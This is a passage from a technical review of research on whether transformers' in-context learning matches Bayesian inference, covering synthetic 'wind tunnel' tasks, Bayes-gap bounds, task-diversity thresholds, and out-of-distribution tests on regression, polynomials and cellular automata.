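*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) first used this reasoning to explain in-context learning in language models. In this account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and a model must infer the concept to predict the text. The model can infer a concept from a few examples in a prompt in the same way. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish".

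Such prompts are unlikely as documents, because a biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the forecast still becomes optimal as the examples accumulate, if each example does more to distinguish the right concept from the others than the odd format does to obscure it. They assumed that the model fits the distribution of its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training documents.

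The first assumption obscures a problem that appeared in the paper's own experiments. On an artificial dataset, larger models were more accurate on prompts than smaller models with the same training loss. This can happen because prompts are so rare among training sequences that they barely affect the loss.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for ordinary text, so researchers rely on indirect checks such as martingale tests, which examine whether a model's forecasts stay the same on average as it extends a sequence with its own predictions. Agarwal and colleagues instead built artificial tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels, where a formula gives the correct forecast at every step.

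In one task, the network saw a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. No output occurred twice, so after ten pairs each of the ten unused outputs had a probability of 1/10. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings, and every training batch contained new ones, so memorising them could not help. Another task used hidden Markov models, systems that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. Each sequence came from a new five-state system and began with a header listing that system's probabilities. The network had to work out from the symbols how likely each state was.

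The researchers compared the entropy of the network's forecast, a measure of its uncertainty in bits, with the exact value. Transformers with about 2.7 million weights were off by an average of 0.003 bits in the pairing task and 0.000075 bits in the hidden-state task. Two forecasts can have the same entropy but assign different probabilities to the outcomes, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. That match was still close but less striking, with the networks misplacing 2.7% of their probability on new inputs in the pairing task and 1.8% in the hidden-state task.

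Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with three other designs. Mamba keeps a running summary of the sequence and updates it in a way that depends on the input. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, and the multilayer perceptron has neither attention nor recurrence. They also added a recall task in which the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one symbol.

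| Design | Entropy error, pairing task (bits) | Entropy error, hidden-state task (bits) | Accuracy, recall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

The transformer's error of 0.049 bits on hidden states is about 650 times that of the network reported above, which was nearly the same size but had been optimised for this task by the researchers. Transformers can therefore match Bayesian inference extremely closely, but the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

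The tasks are also narrower than the phrase "Bayesian inference" suggests. In the pairing task, a network only has to keep track of the used outputs and spread its probability evenly over the rest, so it can match a posterior over 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings without representing any of them. In the hidden-state task, the header gives the rule, so the network doesn't have to discover it. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to eliminating hypotheses and tracking hidden states, and exclude general Bayesian model selection. They did include a regression task, in which a transformer estimated three unknown weights from six noisy examples. The transformer's forecast diverged from the exact one by 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits), a sixth of the multilayer perceptron's divergence.

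A first test of extrapolation used sequences longer than those in training. The hidden-state transformer, trained on sequences of 20 symbols, had an average error of 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. The error at 50 is nearly 400 times the error at the training length but still small, since a forecast over five outcomes can have an entropy of up to 2.3 bits. The error grew smoothly past the twentieth symbol, which the researchers take as evidence of a general procedure. They then trained a variant without attention in its last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. Testing only at the training length would have missed this failure, because both networks closely match Bayes' theorem there.

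*Universal priors* (2026) describes a transformer that very closely matched the exact Bayesian estimate on the lengths it was trained on. On other lengths, it behaved like an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior and so gives the evidence too much or too little weight.

Rules with hidden structure are harder to learn. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, and the table linking symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, an exact Bayesian learner whose model included an unknown table of this kind lost 0.038 bits per token compared with a forecaster given all the details. A Bayesian learner whose model left out the pairs lost 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, so they had gained little or nothing from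 the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040.

A network too small to carry out exact Bayesian inference may approximate it. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, discuss earlier findings that transformers with one or a few layers give answers close to those of gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. They hypothesize that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such networks can carry out.

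### Separating the network's error from the uncertainty of the task

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide the average squared error of in-context predictions into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the examples in the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the network. Suppose the examples leave two equally likely answers, 4 and 6. The Bayesian prediction is 5 and the posterior variance is 1. A network that answers 5.2 has an expected squared error of 1.04, of which 0.04 is the Bayes gap. Better training can remove only that 0.04, because reducing the posterior variance requires more examples.

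For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network computes, d the number of values in an example, and s a measure of how smoothly the Bayesian forecast responds to changes in the prompt. More features allow a better approximation but need more data. Longer prompts help too, but they can't fully replace additional prompts, because of the 1/N term. The researchers also trained an ordinary transformer of the GPT-2 type on a mixture of linear and nonlinear tasks. A formula with both N and p explained 91% of the variation in its Bayes gap, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less.

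The proof assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training data. The division into two parts also requires the test tasks to come from the same mixture as the training tasks. Otherwise, the posterior variance no longer measures the error of exact inference. For example, the learner that fitted a straight line to a parabola had a posterior variance close to zero at x = 3 but an error of more than 6.

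A separate theorem covers changes in the inputs when the tasks and noise stay the same. It limits the change in the Bayes gap to a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the training and test prompt distributions, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The constant is larger if the network's output or the exact Bayesian forecast changes sharply with small changes in the prompt. An exact Bayesian learner has no Bayes gap on any inputs, so any increase in the gap comes from the network's imperfect imitation of one. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it guarantees that a small enough shift changes the gap very little, but it doesn't establish whether a large shift will cause serious errors.

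### From memorising tasks to generalising

So far the training sequences have come from an unlimited supply of tasks. If training covers only a fixed list of tasks, the network could learn a prior over that list or over the wider distribution the list came from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, worked out the predictions that follow from each prior and compared them with those of trained transformers.

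Each of their tasks was a vector w of eight numbers, drawn from a bell-curve distribution. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y equal to w·x plus noise. The researchers fixed a list of M vectors for training and tested the network both on those and on new vectors from the same distribution. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the list forecasts with a weighted average of the M stored vectors, in which vectors that fit the examples better count for more. A Bayesian learner whose prior is the full bell curve uses ridge regression,

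ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X and y contain the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This formula needs no list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising learner and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their forecasts moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the memorising learner's did. The effect of longer training reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, it made the network more like the memorising learner, and above it, more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and making a small network bigger raised it.

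Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best forecast for the training tasks. This departure lets the network solve new tasks. The new tasks were different vectors, but they came from the same bell curve as the training tasks.

Panwar and colleagues found a similar change with more complicated functions. Each function combined ten of the 55 possible squares and products of ten input variables, which allows about 29 billion selections. They trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 of these selections. As the number of training selections increased, the networks did better on new selections and worse on those used in training, until the two errors were equal. Exact inference with a prior over the training selections would have kept its advantage on those selections.

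Panwar and colleagues also repeated the regression experiment and followed the networks through training. With between 128 and 2,048 tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose again as training continued, which they call forgetting. The finished networks lay between the two Bayesian learners. Forgetting is hard to reconcile with any account that treats a network as having one fixed prior. The same network can extrapolate to new tasks at one point in training and fail later, while its error on the training tasks stays low.

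Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the forgetting as a trade between loss and complexity. They treat the network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising forecasts. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γ t^(1−α) (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

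The first term contains the difference between the two learners' losses on the training tasks. It favours memorising and grows with training. The second term contains the difference in their complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each learner needs. It favours generalising, because a memorising learner has to store every task. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. With a moderate number of tasks, the loss term eventually overtakes it, and the network stops generalising and starts memorising. With very many tasks, memorising requires so much storage and reduces the loss so little that the loss term may not overtake the complexity term in any practical training run.

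The three constants α, β and γ have to be fitted to the network's outputs. After being fitted on part of the data, the formula predicted transformers' forecasts at other stages of training and with other numbers of tasks. It explained 97% of the variation on average for regression, and did about as well on two other kinds of task. It also correctly predicted that the time before forgetting grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, and the fit reproduces this with a smaller penalty on complexity.

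Wurgaft and colleagues find that even with many tasks, further training slowly moves a network towards memorising. This finding conflicts with Raventós and colleagues, whose threshold may partly reflect how long researchers trained their networks. Wurgaft and colleagues' model covers only settings where two strategies explain nearly all of a network's behaviour. They fitted it to sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work.

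### Agreement with which prior?

Raventós and colleagues call a network non-Bayesian when it generalises, but Wurgaft and colleagues call the same behaviour Bayesian under a prior that covers the wider distribution of tasks or favours simple solutions. They largely agree on the facts and use different labels because they assume different priors. Being free to choose the prior weakens the claim that a network is Bayesian, since someone who chooses it after seeing the network's answers can make many different behaviours fit. The claim is much stronger when researchers fix the prior first, as in the wind tunnels.

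A network that matches Bayesian inference also learns its prior from the training data. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the networks' predictions showed no bias toward any of them. When low frequencies were more common, the predictions were biased toward low frequencies after a few examples, and making high frequencies more common reversed the bias.

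Trained transformers can closely match even the mistakes of a Bayesian learner. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on symbols that each stood for two independently changing values, this time with a fixed table, and then scrambled the labels in the test so that the two values were no longer independent. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of an exact Bayesian learner that still assumed independence was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a forecaster that knew the true source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

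## What happens when the true task lies outside the training tasks?

Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on new regression tasks drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. A harder test uses tasks from a region that training left out. An exact Bayesian learner whose prior excludes that region can never infer a task there. Transformers sometimes can, depending on how much of the task space their training covered and on whether the test changes the tasks or the inputs.

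### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used the same kind of task, y = w·x, but with ten weights instead of eight and with or without added noise. All the weight vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained only on vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction, the pole. These vectors form a cap, which is a hemisphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at φ = 180°. The researchers trained a transformer for every φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on tasks at various angles δ from the pole.

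Without noise, transformers trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. Transformers trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even at δ = 175°, almost opposite the pole. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition came at about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of the sphere's surface lies near its equator. But the share of tasks covered does not seem to determine where the transition occurs. Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The transition also occurred at about 120° in transformers with two, three and ten layers.

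### Why exact inference cannot leave the cap

Suppose the true task w* lies outside the cap and a Bayesian learner's prior is uniform over the cap. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so a candidate w has an average squared error of |w − w*|², apart from the noise. With Gaussian noise, a smaller squared error means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

As noisy examples accumulate, the posterior therefore settles on the allowed task nearest to the truth. This task is on the edge of the cap, at an angle of δ − φ from w*. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the learner's squared error approaches

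2 − 2 cos(δ − φ)

For φ = 60° and δ = 175°, the error is about 2.85. A learner that always answered zero would have an error of only 1.

With few examples, many tasks in the cap remain plausible, and the learner's forecast uses their average. An average of vectors on the cap usually lies inside the sphere, in the cap's convex hull, the solid piece that a flat cut along the cap's edge would slice off. The hull's nearest point to w* is closer than any point on the cap. It has a squared error of (cos φ − cos δ)², and no posterior over the cap can produce a lower error.

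| Half-angle of the training cap | Error of exact inference at δ = 175° after many noisy examples | Lowest error that any average over the cap could have |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2.85 | 2.24 |
| 90° | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Goddard and colleagues found that transformers could do better at 175° than exact inference with the training prior. In a larger set of experiments, they counted a transformer as generalising beyond its cap only if its squared error there was below 0.04. A transformer that meets this standard after training on a cap of 135° or less makes predictions that no average over its training tasks could produce. The successful transformers therefore extrapolate by departing from Bayesian inference under their training prior. They might still match Bayesian inference under a wider prior, though Goddard and colleagues leave open which one.

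### What the specialised transformers gain

The transformers trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside their caps when the prompt contained few examples. Least squares assumes nothing about which weights are likely, so it needs ten noise-free examples to determine ten weights. With five, the shortest weight vector that fits has an average squared error of 0.5. A learner that uses the position of the cap starts with a much better guess. On long prompts, however, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Transformers trained on caps above the transition performed much like least squares at every prompt length, although their error did not fall to zero after ten examples.

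The size of this gain may help explain the transition. In ten dimensions, guessing the average of a 60° cap before seeing any examples gives a squared error about 0.37 lower than guessing zero. For a 120° cap the difference is only about 0.001, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn where the cap ends. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the difference at 120° is about 0.06, yet the transition happens at nearly the same angle.

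A transformer needs enough training tasks as well as a wide region to draw them from, as the task-number threshold of Raventós and colleagues would suggest. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, using caps of every size. Some failed even on new tasks inside their cap, others succeeded only inside it, and those trained on many tasks from a large cap succeeded everywhere. They saw similar transitions at about 135° for yes-or-no answers, and at about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear functions, depending on how they drew the functions' parameters.

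### When the prompt changes, least squares fails as a description

Early experiments suggested that transformers learn least squares itself. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the linear-function test, using tasks with 20 weights. After 20 noise-free examples, enough for least squares to be exact, the transformer's error was 0.02, and after 40 it was 0.0006. Because the test tasks were very different from those in training, the paper concluded that the network encodes an algorithm for learning linear functions.

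Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested this conclusion by removing half of the 20 dimensions from training. They restricted the training inputs to a ten-dimensional subspace in one experiment and the weight vectors in another, then tested the transformers on the ten dimensions at right angles to that subspace. Least squares worked as well as before, but the transformers' errors rose sharply in both experiments. When the researchers mixed directions from inside and outside the training subspace, the error grew gradually with the share from outside.

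Exact Bayesian inference would give different results in the two experiments. If every training task has its weights in one subspace, the training prior excludes all weight vectors outside it. For a task at right angles to the subspace, the nearest allowed weight vector is zero, so exact inference fails too. But when only the inputs are restricted, the weight vectors still come from a bell curve over all 20 dimensions. A Bayesian learner that knew how the researchers generated the data would recover the weights in the new directions from a few examples. The transformer failed because it had never been trained on inputs in those directions, much as the networks of Izmailov and colleagues had never received a signal from the corner pixels.

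This also helps reconcile the result with the findings on spherical caps. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that differ in every direction, so training involves all ten weights, whereas Hill and colleagues' subspace leaves out ten directions. Goddard and colleagues likewise expect failure on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks, because the two have nothing in common by their measure of similarity.

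Hill and colleagues also found that least squares had errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the transformers' on familiar prompts with more than 20 examples. This is weaker evidence against the earlier conclusion, because least squares has essentially no error on noise-free data, so the error of any approximation is large by comparison. Their test of input size provides stronger evidence. When they multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by a factor of up to ten, the error of a transformer trained on one input size grew rapidly, while least squares was unaffected. Training on three sizes substantially reduced the problem.

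A procedure can resemble least squares on familiar prompts and fail when the inputs grow. Suppose that y = wx and the inputs have an average square of 1. The average of xy over many examples is then close to w, and multiplying it by a new input gives a good forecast. If all the inputs double, the average becomes 4w and the forecast is four times too large. Least squares avoids this by dividing by the average of x² in the prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves a related result for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. That network still predicts well when only the distribution of the final input changes, but not when the distribution of all the prompt's inputs changes. Training it on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix the problem.

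### Is the failure un-Bayesian?

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, report a similar failure with polynomials of degree one to six. They trained transformers on noise-free examples with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients drawn from wider ranges. Least squares stayed exact, but the transformers' errors rose abruptly, which the researchers describe as a cliff.

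For straight lines, y = ax + b, an exact Bayesian learner with the training prior rules out any coefficient outside the range −1 to 1. If the examples contain slight noise, its posterior eventually settles on the nearest allowed values, so it estimates a true slope of 4 as 1. When the test coefficients range from −s to s, its average squared error is 4(s − 1)³ / (9s).

| Range of test coefficients | Transformer's squared error | Error of exact inference with the training prior |
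|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.69 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 32.40 |

The transformer does somewhat better than exact inference at every wider range, but performance drops sharply for both. These results show that a learner can behave unlike least squares and still behave like a Bayesian, because least squares has no prior that excludes large coefficients. Similar averages don't show, however, that the network cuts off coefficients as the Bayesian learner does.

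Naim and colleagues blame the transformer's design instead. The standard design rescales the network's internal activity just before the output. They prove that this keeps every prediction within fixed limits, so no such network can follow a rising line indefinitely. But a transformer they trained without this rescaling still had an error of 0.63 at a range of −3 to 3 and 36 at −10 to 10, so the output limit is not the main cause of the sharp rise in error.

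The evidence for a fault in the transformer's design is stronger when the inputs fall outside the training range but the coefficients stay within it. Exact inference can still handle these inputs because the true line is in its hypothesis space, but the transformer's predictions levelled off at fixed values. Naim and colleagues measured how the first layer spread its attention over the prompt. When the new input came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the attention was as concentrated as if split equally among 1.8 positions. Spreading the attention more evenly did not restore accuracy, even in transformers trained that way from the start, so concentrated attention may be only part of the cause.

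### Mixtures of function families

Training tasks can take more than one form. In an early study of mixtures, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on functions from two families, as reported in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. One mixture contained linear functions of 20 variables, half with 20 nonzero weights and half with only two. After 16 examples, a transformer trained on the mixture did about as well on each family as one trained on that family alone. It had learnt to tell from the examples which family a function came from. When the researchers tested it on functions with three to seven nonzero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised transformers.

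Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether a transformer could combine the families of functions it had learnt. They trained it on straight lines and cosine waves, and it predicted each well. It also made reasonable predictions for a weighted sum of a line and a wave if one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and bore little relation to the examples.

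Exact inference would fail here too, since neither family contains the sum, but it would approach the line or wave that fits best. Similarly, a transformer trained only on lines predicted something close to the line of best fit. The transformer trained on both families did worse than misspecification alone would explain. A model's wrong answer outside the training tasks therefore need not be the answer to some familiar task.

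The researchers also tested waves with unusual frequencies. In training, the frequency averaged 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. These had a low but nonzero prior probability, so the failure seems to be due more to the scarcity of training examples than to the support of the prior.

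### Training on more extreme tasks

One way to prepare a model for unusual tasks is to include more of them in training. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare training distributions with light and heavy tails. Extreme tasks are more common under heavy tails because the probability falls more slowly away from the centre. The bell curve has light tails, while the Student-t distribution has heavier ones that grow heavier still as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, decreases.

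Azizian and Hasan first analyse an exact Bayesian learner. If π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task θ*, they prove that after T examples the average divergence between the tasks the learner considers likely and the true task is at most

(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T) · log(1/π(θ*)) + a term of order (log T)/T

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the measure of divergence. The logarithm describes how much a low prior probability can slow the learner down. For a task with one parameter, 20 standard deviations from the centre, it is about 201 under a bell curve but only 12 under a Student-t distribution with the same variance and three degrees of freedom. At two standard deviations, the bell curve has the advantage, with 2.9 against 3.7. If the density at the true task is zero, the error need not vanish however long the prompt is.

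Transformers trained on linear regression followed the same pattern. Azizian and Hasan trained them on tasks drawn from either a bell curve or heavier-tailed Student-t distributions with the same variance, then shifted the test tasks away from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, the bell curve gave the lowest error for small shifts, while the heavy-tailed distributions gave lower errors for large ones. This advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks, as a second theorem predicts, because a finite sample represents a heavy-tailed distribution less reliably. Heavy tails also helped with large shifts when transformers predicted the next step of a random process that drifts back towards an average value.

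With heavy tails, training occasionally includes tasks that it would otherwise almost never include. Heavy tails don't help with a kind of task that the distribution excludes altogether, such as the sum of a line and a wave. The theorem about unusual tasks also assumes a Bayes-optimal learner, and the spherical caps show that a transformer can solve a task that had zero probability in training. Azizian and Hasan's argument is therefore a good guide to how training data affect performance on rare tasks, but it doesn't establish a limit on what transformers can do.

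### Putting the prior in the prompt

A transformer trained in the usual way stores its prior in its weights, so a user who knows that the current tasks differ from the training tasks has no direct way to convey this to the model. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) supply this information in the prompt by placing 20 datasets from related tasks before the examples of the target task. The tasks share a prior, which the transformer must infer from the 20 datasets and apply to the target task. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian inference.

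In the simplest experiment, each task's weights came from a bell curve whose centre varied from prompt to prompt between −8 and 8. Within this range, the transformer's forecasts closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian calculation. The researchers also checked that the transformer used the related datasets as evidence about the prior, not as extra examples of the target task. For centres outside the range, the transformer did better than the hierarchical calculation when the target task had few examples. The calculation excluded centres outside the range, while the transformer could apparently extrapolate to them, as the transformers trained on large caps did.

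The transformer extrapolated less well to priors with heavier tails. Zhu and colleagues used Student-t priors and varied the degrees of freedom, ν. A transformer trained only on ν ≈ 20, which is close to a bell curve, still worked at ν ≈ 2.7. It became much less accurate at ν = 1 and below, where the tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean. Transformers had to train on other heavy-tailed priors to handle these, and those whose training extended to ν ≈ 0.14 or lower were nearly exact across the whole range. The hierarchical calculation, restricted to the same training priors, succeeded and failed on almost the same priors as the transformers. The limit here therefore seems to come from the training distribution and the difficulty of the problem, not from a fault peculiar to transformers.

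The researchers then applied the method to temperature records, using datasets from the same region at other times as the related tasks. When the model was trained on data from all of 2019, adding two related datasets reduced the average squared error on other data from that year from 0.004 to 0.003, and forecasts for 2020 also improved. But when it was trained on only the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half, adding the datasets raised the error from 0.007 to 1.254. In a check on the last two weeks of June, the error had been slightly lower with the datasets (0.006) than without them (0.007). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learnt relationships between the datasets that no longer held when the season changed. A redesigned version that ignored the order of the related datasets had a much smaller error of 0.057 with them, though it too did better without them.

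## When do models apply rules they were never trained on?

Transformers trained on tasks from large spherical caps solved tasks that an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior could never infer. This kind of success can happen in two ways. The training data may determine the answer indirectly, so the network only has to work out what follows from the data. Or the data may leave the answer open, and the network's inductive bias happens to favour the right one.

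### A missing entry in a rule

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and its two neighbours' values, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a table of eight entries describes the whole rule.

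Gray withheld one entry. Wherever the chosen pattern occurred in training, at any time step, the network received no penalty for a wrong prediction of the cell's next value. Suppose that the withheld pattern is 110, for which the correct output is 0. The other seven entries are:

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
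| Three | 001 | 1 |

The three most similar patterns all give the wrong answer. If a pattern that differs in d cells has weight w(d), the patterns with output 1 have a total weight of 3w(1) + w(3), and those with output 0 have 3w(2). As long as closer patterns weigh at least as much as distant ones, the total for 0 can never exceed the total for 1. The same is true of every entry, because changing one cell always reverses the output of XOR. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

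The transformers had two layers and learnt to predict four successive steps of a 101-cell row. Each run withheld one of the eight entries and succeeded if the network was at least 70% accurate on it. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all with 010 or 101 withheld. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes with one of the other six entries withheld, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for each of four entries, including 110, but only three succeeded for 000 and four for 111.

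### How later steps reveal the missing entry

Consider a row with two adjacent ones and zeros everywhere else:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| One step later | 0 0 1 0 ? 1 0 0 |
| Two steps later | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

At the start, the fifth cell and its neighbours form the pattern 110, so the network gets no feedback on the fifth cell's next value. If that value is 0, the fourth cell and its neighbours form 100 after one step, which the known entry maps to 1. If it is 1, they form 101, which the known entry maps to 0. In the training data, the fourth cell is 1 at the second step, so the missing value must be 0.

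A Bayesian learner that considers all 256 possible rules for three cells would reach the same conclusion. The seven known entries leave two rules, which are equally likely to produce the data from a single step, so the choice between them depends on the prior, as it did for the number 32. Over two steps, one of the rules has a likelihood of zero. Gray checked this with an equation solver, which could always determine the withheld values from two steps but never from one.

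The experiment convincingly refutes the claim that transformers can only judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. But the data contained ample indirect evidence about the withheld entry, so it was not in an uncovered region. That evidence isn't enough for every learner, since a random forest of 500 trees, trained on the known cells at all four steps, scored below 1% on the two entries where Gray tested it.

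The transformer could use the evidence because of how Gray trained it. Its predicted probabilities for one step became its input for the next, so a mistake on a withheld cell increased the penalty on later cells, and training adjusted the weights to reduce it. Gray tested how much this mattered on Rule D, which looks at five cells, with 8 of its 32 entries withheld. All ten runs succeeded, but only one in ten did when Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back. When the network predicted only a single step, no runs succeeded, and their average accuracy was 63.1%, about what a constant guess would achieve. The amount of indirect evidence also mattered. Every run still succeeded with 14 entries withheld, but none did with 16.

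### A missing combination of operators

Gray's second test used seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR and OR applied to their binary digits. Each problem gave five numbers, a, b, c, d and u. Applying one operator to a and b, then a second operator to the result and c, produces d. The network had to identify both operators and apply the second to the intermediate result and u. For example, given 12, 9, 1, 5 and 2, only XOR followed by OR produces 5 from the first three numbers. The network should write that 12 XOR 9 is 5, and that 5 OR 2 is 7.

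Gray withheld each of the 49 ordered pairs of operators in turn and trained networks on the other 48. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9% to 73%, compared with 88% to 94% on the trained pairs. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. Networks did much better when they wrote out the intermediate result. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% when the network had to name only the operators.

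Training included every operator in both positions, so only the combination was new. Gray also tried a program that estimates each operator's table from the training problems and then tests all 49 pairs. It was at least 99% accurate on the seven withheld pairs for which Gray gives results. The training data was therefore nearly sufficient for a learner that treats the two operators as separate parts that can occur in any combination. A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the 48 trained pairs could never infer the missing one. The transformers acted as if their hypothesis space included the missing pair, but not reliably.

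Chess is a larger example of familiar parts in new arrangements. *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a transformer with 270 million parameters consistently made legal moves in positions unlike those in its training data.

### Prompts that no training rule could produce

In some tests, the training data leave the answer open. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained networks on strings that obey two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, but a network can still satisfy the other rule by adding an "a" to equalise the numbers. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

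This prompt has probability zero under the training distribution, so the posterior is undefined. A network that stopped immediately or added more b's would fit the training data as well as one that followed the rule, so success depends on inductive bias.

Transformers were the best of five network designs on the four more complex languages, but they did badly on two simpler ones that require an even number of a's. In one of these, their completions of rule-breaking prompts met the requirement 45% of the time, compared with 86% for an LSTM and 50% for random guessing. But their completions of ordinary prompts met it only 39% of the time, so they had not learnt the rule. Checking whether the number of a's is even means computing XOR over the whole string, which is harder than XOR over three cells.

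*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) also found that small transformers can combine rules in new ways when the posterior is undefined. The researchers conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this. A companion paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture. A Bayesian account could still work if the prior were widened to include strings that obey only one of the rules, but the training data alone would not justify that prior.

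They also found that transformers are less prone than exact inference to settle on a single component of the training mixture. *A Research Question*, a note on the same problem, gives a simple case where this would help. One symbol appears a third of the time in half of the training sequences and two thirds of the time in the rest. In the test sequence, it appears half of the time. Exact inference assigns nearly all its probability to one source, although both are wrong, as it did with the fair coin that the learner assumed to be biased. For example, ten more occurrences than absences give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the source where the symbol is more common. The learner then forecasts the symbol with a probability of almost 2/3, and its log loss is 0.085 bits per symbol higher than that of the best forecast. An equal mixture of the two sources would forecast exactly 1/2.

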